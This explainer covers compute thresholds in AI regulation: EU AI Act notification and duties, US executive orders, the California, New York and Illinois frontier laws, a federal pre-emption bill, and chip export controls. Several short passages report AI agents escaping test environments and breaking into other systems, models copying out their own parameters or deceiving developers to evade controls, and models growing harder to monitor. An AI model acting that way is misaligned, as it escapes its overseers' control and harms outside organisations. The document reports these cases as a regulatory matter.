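If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the operations for all 100. The total is therefore larger than the 6ND of the pretraining run, but much smaller than all the compute a company uses for research. Excluding safety tests from the count makes sense, because a developer close to the threshold could otherwise stay below it by testing less.

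Providers can estimate the total from the model's size and training data, as in the earlier formula, or from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they ran, H their theoretical peak speed and U the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 H100-hours to train. With a peak of 9.89×10^14 operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, its training used about 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

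An operation counts the same toward the threshold whatever its numerical precision, so a developer who trains with the faster 8-bit numbers can reach it for roughly half the money.

The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes to be accurate within 30 per cent. A provider could therefore estimate in good faith that a model took 8×10^24 operations, below the threshold, when it had taken 1.04×10^25, above it.

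### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pretraining starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, they should send the notice then. Otherwise they have to track their compute during training and after release. In the notice, the provider gives the number of operations to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at that number.

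Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed that companies give notice at a similar point, when they commit resources to pretraining. They also asked for a clearer definition of how certain the company has to be. The company does not have to wait for a reply to its notice before starting the run, or show beforehand that the model will be safe.

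In the same notice, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It has to supply evidence, such as benchmark scores, or forecast scores if the model is still in training. The Commission also advises providers to describe the model's architecture, data and training techniques. The Commission then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question.

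Safety measures do not count in favour of an exemption, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still has risks for its provider to manage. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of the notice, so a model just above 10^25 FLOP should have a better chance of an exemption each year as the frontier advances. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission decides, and an exemption ends them from the day the provider hears of it. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

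The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the amount of training compute. A provider can ask for a designation to be reassessed after six months.

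### The duties, including energy records

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it built and tested the model, give other companies the information they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some of these requirements, but not if they pose systemic risk.

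Article 55 sets extra duties for providers of models with systemic risk, who must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission wants them to address, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over the model. Serious incidents include the theft of a model's parameters and cases where the model itself copies them out of the developer's systems. The duties apply from the start of the large pretraining run until the model goes out of use.

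Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that do not sign it must explain what they do instead and can expect more questions from the Commission.

Under Annex XI of the Act, the technical documentation must also include the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A provider that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. Under the example run's assumptions, 1.1×10^25 FLOP would require about 11 GWh. The true figure would be higher if much of the compute went to RL training.

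This record would be of little use to people living near a data centre such as Colossus. The provider keeps it for the authorities to see on request and does not have to publish it. It also covers the energy used by one model rather than a site's turbines, exhaust or water. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk do not have to produce it. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed energy reporting among the matters that could wait, so more detailed rules are unlikely soon.

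### A model that crosses the line, and a firm that modifies it

Suppose that company A uses 8×10^24 FLOP to pretrain a model, which leaves it below the threshold. It then adds 3×10^24 FLOP of RL training:

8×10^24 + 3×10^24 = 1.1×10^25 FLOP

The model is now above the threshold, so A must meet the Article 55 obligations. If A planned the RL training from the outset, it should have included that training in its estimate and notified the Commission at that stage. If A decided on the training later, the two-week notification period began when A knew the total would pass 10^25.

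Company B takes A's model and spends another 4×10^24 FLOP on training it further. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original training compute:

1.1×10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.7×10^24 FLOP

B has exceeded this limit. Because A's model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. B must therefore notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties for its version. Its technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only what B added.

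If B did not know A's total and could not estimate it, the limit would be a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. B would exceed that too. But a firm that used 3.5×10^24 FLOP would become a provider only if A had kept its total secret. If A had done the extra training itself, there would be no new provider, because the Commission treats all of a company's later work on a model as part of the same model.

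The one-third rule protects businesses that adapt existing models for their own use. A Commission spokesperson said in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that a small modification should not create an undue burden. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit.

Because the limit is relative, it is very high for the largest models. A third of the 3.8×10^25 FLOP that Meta used for Llama 3 is nearly 1.3×10^25. A company could therefore use more compute than the systemic-risk threshold to modify Llama 3 without becoming a provider under this test. Small modifications can also be dangerous. Removing the safety training from Llama 2 Chat took far less than a third of the original compute. The guidelines call the one-third rule "indicative", and the underlying criterion is whether a modification significantly changes the model's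 generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission therefore has some room to act in such cases, but a company that checks only the compute figure would not expect it to.

### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3 per cent of that turnover. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

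None of these powers limits how much compute a company may use. If the Commission recalls a model, people in the EU lose access to it, but the company has already used the compute to train it.

Evaluating a frontier model takes expertise and access. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* describes draft rules under which the Commission could request a model's source code and parameters as well as ordinary access to it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. The unit can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

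The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of questions covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The AI Office sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks about compliance.

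Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions from the Commission about Article 55. The compute threshold therefore already affects which providers the Commission questions about safety.

The Commission sharpened its tone after AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September, a spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to get their models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

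In early November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She also said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

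Virkkunen said that requests for information were the first step and that investigations could follow. An open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to go further, with measures ranging from evaluating models to fining companies and taking models off the market.

### The case for compute as a first filter

To supervise risky models, a regulator first has to identify them, preferably before release. Capability tests cannot identify them at the start of a training run, because there is no model to test yet. The parameter count is known by then, but training compute reflects both the parameter count and the amount of training data.

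Pistillo and colleagues add in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that a regulator can set the threshold high enough to spare small companies and universities. Using 10^25 FLOP costs about $21 million, so few of them could cross the threshold by accident. Some capabilities may also appear abruptly as models grow, which is a reason to examine large models closely even when smaller ones seem harmless. For example, OpenAI's early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, but results rose well above chance at about 2×10^22 FLOP.

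Other researchers dispute this, arguing that such jumps come from tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers, and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter in practice. That seems right for many dangers, since instructions that almost produce a working weapon are much less dangerous than instructions that do.

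Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute to choose which models to scrutinize, but should not rely on it alone to decide which safety measures to require. The AI Act largely follows this approach. Passing the threshold triggers an assessment of the model, and the measures depend on the risks the provider finds. Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study and the work by Sastry and colleagues on compute governance, so the agreement among these publications is less independent than it might appear.

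Erben and colleagues consider compute the best measure available before deployment. They would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advise against using it to track a particular level of capability. This more modest aim is easier to defend because a regulator only has to know roughly which runs are the largest.

### Where compute and capability diverge

The most familiar objection is that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that this progress is equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, four doublings in three years mean that a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 6×10^23 in 2026. With the threefold annual improvement mentioned earlier, it would take about 4×10^23. Both figures are well below the systemic-risk threshold.

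Developers have made their largest training runs much larger. The European Commission wrote in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that only "a handful of companies" developed models with systemic risk. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

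The threshold is therefore too low to single out the most advanced models and too high to include every model that matches the best of 2023. The Act's wording supports raising it, since the Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, and the Commission says that this is not a fixed level. But if the danger comes from a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help build a biological weapon, regulators also need to look at some models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP.

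Distillation makes this harder. A developer can train a small model on text that a large one has written, so that the small model acquires some of the large one's abilities at a much lower cost. Take the hypothetical model from the first section, with 500 billion parameters and 10^26 FLOP of training, and let it write 2 trillion tokens for a student with 50 billion parameters:

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
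|---|---|---|
| Writing the training text | 2 × (5×10^11) × (2×10^12) | 2×10^24 |
| Training the student | 6 × (5×10^10) × (2×10^12) | 6×10^23 |
| Total for the student | | 2.6×10^24 |

When a student model is trained on text generated by a large model, the developer must count the compute used to generate the text if the text is private, but not the 10^26 FLOP used to train the large model. The student's total is then about a quarter of the threshold. Counting the large model's training would be too strict, because every student of a frontier model would then count as a systemic risk, however weak it was. The uncounted compute may be smaller for a company that distils its own model, since the Commission takes a broad view of what belongs to the same model's development. It is larger for a company that trains a model on a competitor's output.

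Running a finished model for longer can improve its results, but the EU counts only some of the operations this takes. Erben and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, which produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The operations count towards the total if the developer uses such reasoning to create private training data, but not if a customer pays for more of it after release.

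Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took more compute to train than GPT-5. This is a serious problem for ranking models by compute, but less serious for a threshold used as a filter. Both models are probably well above 10^25 FLOP, and if so, the same duties apply to both. Distillation and algorithmic progress matter more to the EU's rules because they can produce a capable model below the threshold, which its developer has no duty to report.

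Erben and colleagues accept that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. They also say their recommendations would probably have been different if they had written the study a year earlier.

### Changing the threshold and adding criteria

Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission can do so through a delegated act, without new legislation.

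Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold as a priority for the year, but by April the Commission had not committed to a new figure. Bertuzzi sees a tension between keeping the rules up to date and keeping them predictable. A developer who reserves chips months ahead needs to know which duties will apply when the training run ends. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold at regular intervals, so that companies would at least know when to expect a change.

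A higher threshold would let the Commission's small evaluation team concentrate on fewer models. It would still miss capable models trained with little compute, and it would exclude some models that are now covered. To cover either group, the Commission would have to rely on designation and on criteria such as benchmark results or number of users. But the same internal note listed work on the criteria for systemic risk among the tasks to postpone. Until that work is done, raising the threshold would mostly reduce companies' obligations and do little to help the Commission identify dangerous models.

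Designation also depends on the Commission finding out about the model. The developer has no duty to notify it, so the information has to come from the scientific panel, the Commission's own research or outsiders. The Commission has set up a complaint tool and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could help.

Even above the threshold, the Commission depends largely on what providers tell it. The open letter in Uuk's newsletter calls on the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about compute and evaluation results. Erben and colleagues suggest checking a declared total by comparing an estimate based on the hardware with one based on the model's size and data. Undeclared runs are harder to find. For these, they look to whistleblowers and the monitoring of large clusters, though a developer could try to evade monitoring by spreading the training over many sites.

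## American reporting rules: from the 2023 executive order to state laws

The United States required companies to report large training runs before the EU did, but the federal rule lasted less than 15 months. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. The federal rule required companies to report training runs while they were still planning them. Under the state laws, training compute mainly determines which companies are covered, and most of the duties concern what those companies do with a finished model.

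### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies did not need permission to start such training runs, but they had to tell the government about them while planning or carrying them out. They also had to report who held the model's parameters, how they protected the parameters from theft, and how the model performed in tests designed to provoke dangerous behaviour.

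For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, or about $208,000 of chip time at the prices in the earlier example run. Specialised models need far less compute than chatbots, and AlphaFold 2 would have been below even this threshold.

The order also covered hardware. Anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second had to report its location and total computing power. At 9.89×10^14 operations a second for each H100, that means:

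10^20 ÷ (9.89×10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

The 100,000-chip cluster in the first section would have fallen just below the order's reporting threshold. But the order did not say which numerical precision to use, so an official could have counted the faster 8-bit speed and put the limit at about 50,000 chips. The government would have learned from the cluster reports which sites could carry out a reportable run within a month or two, even if nobody had declared one.

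Biden required these reports under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. Opponents objected that Congress had not meant the act for supervising software. He relied on separate emergency powers for record-keeping on American cloud companies' foreign customers, as he told Congress in *House Document 118-75*.

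A president can rescind an executive order at any time, and Donald Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but never adopted it.

Federal oversight of new models has since been voluntary. Under Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, according to the Federal Register. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not require developers to get a license.

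### California's SB 53

California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and RL training count towards the total.

A frontier developer counts as "large", and has many more duties, if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A loss-making laboratory controlled by a rich parent company is therefore large. The revenue of minority investors does not count.

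Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, most of which a company would normally put on its product page. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

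Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, decide on safeguards, protect unreleased parameters and use outside assessors. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The Act lets each company choose its own risk thresholds, so the main legal constraint is that the company must follow its own framework.

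A developer does not have to file anything before a training run, and it does not have to publish the number of operations, the electricity used or the location of the chips. A Californian who read a company's transparency report would therefore learn little about how the company uses its computing.

The Act goes further on internal use. A large developer must review its safeguards before it uses a model extensively in-house, and its framework must address the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential, though, and the developer writes them itself. The EU's rules apply to internal use only in limited cases.

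The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and many serious escapes might not meet it. Theft of a model's parameters, or loss of control over a model, counts only if it causes death or injury. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 caused no reported injuries. A developer would have to report such an escape in California if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

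### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original version combined the 10^26 threshold with a cost test that covered models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that its duties were broad and not specific enough.

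The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York and exempts academic research. The state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules and enforce them, so New York can tighten the law without new legislation. Large developers pay for the oversight through a levy.

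Illinois followed in early July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the act uses the same template but requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither of the other states does. Developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

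| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for fuller duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| On release | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report |
| Large developers | Framework, internal-use summaries | Framework, internal-use summaries | Framework, internal-use summaries |
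| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

In California, a developer must also alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts New York's cap at $1 million per violation, although Hochul's December 2025 announcement had mentioned $3 million for later violations.

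These fines are small for the companies concerned. Renting 100,000 H100s at $3 an hour each costs $7.2 million a day, so a $1 million fine equals the cost of less than three and a half hours of computing. A company that broke several rules would pay more, and bad publicity might cost it more still. By comparison, the EU can fine a large company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

The Illinois audit should make it harder for a company to publish a framework and ignore it. But the auditor checks whether the company complied with its framework, so a company with undemanding risk thresholds could pass easily. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opposition, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

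### Two companies and the duties they meet

Suppose that company A has annual revenue of $80 million and trains a model with 2×10^26 FLOP. Company B has revenue of $2 billion, and its largest model took 5×10^25 FLOP. Neither has a richer parent, and both sell their models in all three states and in the EU. Once all the state duties apply, their positions are:

| Duty | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
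| Transparency report on release | Yes | No |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | No |
| Published safety framework | No | No |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | No | No |
| Annual audit in Illinois | No | No |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Yes | Yes |

Company A is a frontier developer but not a large one. At $3 per chip-hour, its training run costs about $416 million. That is five times its revenue, so investors must be paying for most of it. The original RAISE Act would have covered the company's model because the run costs more than $100 million. Executive Order 14110 would have required the company to report the run in advance.

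Company B has no obligations under the state laws, regardless of its revenue, because it has not trained a frontier model. If it added 6×10^25 FLOP of RL training, the total would reach 1.1×10^26. B would immediately become a large frontier developer because it already meets the revenue test.

If A never released its model and used it only for its own research, it would no longer have to provide a transparency report, and it is too small to have to provide summaries of internal use. Its remaining duties would be to report critical incidents, to make no false statements about catastrophic risk and, in California, to comply with the law's whistleblower protections. A well-funded laboratory without products could train the largest model in the world with only these duties.

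### Regulating the company or the model

California's legislators added a revenue test to avoid overburdening start-ups, as an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains. They first set the threshold at $100 million and later raised it to $500 million. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for looking at the company for reasons that have little to do with sparing small firms, and suggested a company's spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger for regulation.

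Many of the dangers depend on how an organisation works. Weak security exposes all of a company's models to theft, and staff may rely on an unreleased model to write the software that trains the next one. A single training run is also a poor measure of a developer's activity, since most research computing is used for other work. A company that split its work into many smaller runs could fall below a compute threshold without becoming less capable.

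Revenue is also a flawed measure because it shows whether a company can afford to comply, not whether its models are dangerous. The two can differ widely, as they do at Company A. Spending is a better guide because a laboratory has to pay for chips and researchers long before it has customers.

A bill in Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses both measures. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill keeps the 10^26 threshold and defines a large frontier developer as one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Company A easily meets the revenue condition. If its final run made up 9.6 to 22.6 per cent of its research compute spending, the range that Denain and Wu found, it spent $1.8 billion to $4.3 billion in total. It would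 then have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit. A laboratory with no revenue would still be exempt from these duties, however much it spent.

The bill would still not cover Company B, because the company tests apply only to developers that have passed the compute test. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, even if more efficient algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous.

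California's Act allows its definitions to be broadened or narrowed. The Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered, but only the legislature can adopt its recommendations.

### State rules and federal pre-emption

A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it (pre-emption). The technology industry wants Congress to use this power to create a single set of rules. Opponents fear that Congress would remove the state laws and put little in their place.

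The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump tried to limit these laws through Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would pre-empt conflicting state laws, according to the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

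Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an order alone cannot repeal a statute, but federal pressure can still be effective. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that Colorado weakened its broader AI law before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a frontier AI bill with the same compute and revenue tests as California's died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

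Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, in June 2026, would have suspended state laws on frontier models for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A group of 203 state lawmakers warned that companies would use the preemption clause to attack state laws in court.

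The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. These areas are the core of the three state laws, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three laws as targets. States could still protect children and regulate companies that use AI.

In return, the bill would give the federal government powers that no state has. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, not just whether they follow their own frameworks. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a lot to the verifier's judgment. Loss of control over a model would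 count as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless a new finding justified renewal. The developer could challenge the order at a hearing, where the government would have to justify it. Violations could cost $10 million a day, more than the rent on the 100,000-chip cluster. The Secretary could therefore stop a training run in progress, though a developer would still not need approval to begin one.

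Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. His organisation estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Because the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, it is weak evidence against the frontier laws, which share most of their definitions and apply only to companies that can pay for a training run of about $208 million or more. A developer that reported every incident within 72 hours would meet the usual deadline in all three states. California can also accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule. The industry's case would be stronger if New York's regulator or other states departed from the shared template.

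Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, takes a more mixed position in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle issues such as fraud and children's safety. Frontier safety would then belong mainly to Congress, but Congress has not passed a law, and he plans to reintroduce his bill.

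The November 2026 elections changed the dispute by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress from January. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor pre-emption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. The Illinois audit might then remain in force alongside the federal audit, but someone would have to decide which was more protective. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

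Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, and she will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress. The Democrats' majorities, 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. New York's law and most of Illinois's are due to take effect before the new Congress meets.

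## United States controls on who may buy or rent advanced chips

Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the US government to send the most powerful AI chips to China. Export controls help determine which companies can get the computing to train a large model, while the EU's AI Act and the American state laws impose duties on companies that already have it. The controls depend mainly on where a buyer has its headquarters. In November 2026, the government extended them to Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries.

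### The measure, the licence and the customer check

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls. It claims authority over foreign-made chips if their makers used certain American technology, so the controls also cover the Nvidia processors that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

BIS rates each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers:

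989 × 16 = 15,824

The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but the multiplier is half as large, so its TPP is almost the same. This avoids the uncertainty about numerical precision in the cluster threshold of Executive Order 14110.

Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives the thresholds that BIS adopted in October 2023. The strictest category covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" (roughly, TPP per square millimetre of silicon) of at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 on 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7 and falls into this category. With the same TPP on 700 square millimetres, its density would be 2.9, too low even for the next category down. BIS added the density test because a buyer could otherwise combine many small, efficient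 chips to match a banned one.

An exporter that wants to sell a controlled chip applies for a licence. BIS applies a presumption of denial for some sales, which means it normally refuses the licence, and judges other applications individually on their merits.

The exporter must also identify the customer and its owners. The strictest rules apply to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country in "Country Group D:5", a list of 22 countries under American arms embargoes that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese company cannot avoid the controls by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS confirmed this in May 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

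### From the 2022 rule to the H200

The October 2022 rule covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration argued that China would use them for weapons and human rights abuses. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* (2022) quotes a speech by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, who said that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. For advanced chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Unusually, the United States acted without its allies, targeted a single country, and restricted goods with mostly commercial uses.

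In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip licensing requirements worldwide. The rule sorted countries into tiers, with 18 in the first, limited how many chips some countries could receive, and placed controls on the parameters of advanced models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Shortly before that date, the Trump administration told enforcement officers to ignore the rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). BIS formally repealed it in November 2026, having never enforced it.

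Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. He announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has the same computing speed as the H100 but faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter has to certify that:

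- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American customers
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample of every shipment
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

It must also give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other countries or territories. The government collects a 25 per cent duty when the chips pass through the United States for testing.

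These conditions mattered less than the Chinese government's attitude. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says that the Commerce Department had approved ten Chinese buyers by May 2026, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but that they held back after guidance from the Chinese government. Chinese officials were encouraging companies to use domestic chips and reportedly worried that chips routed through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

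Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter to 25 October, and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if the sales accounted for all the waiting chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments, but gave no reason.

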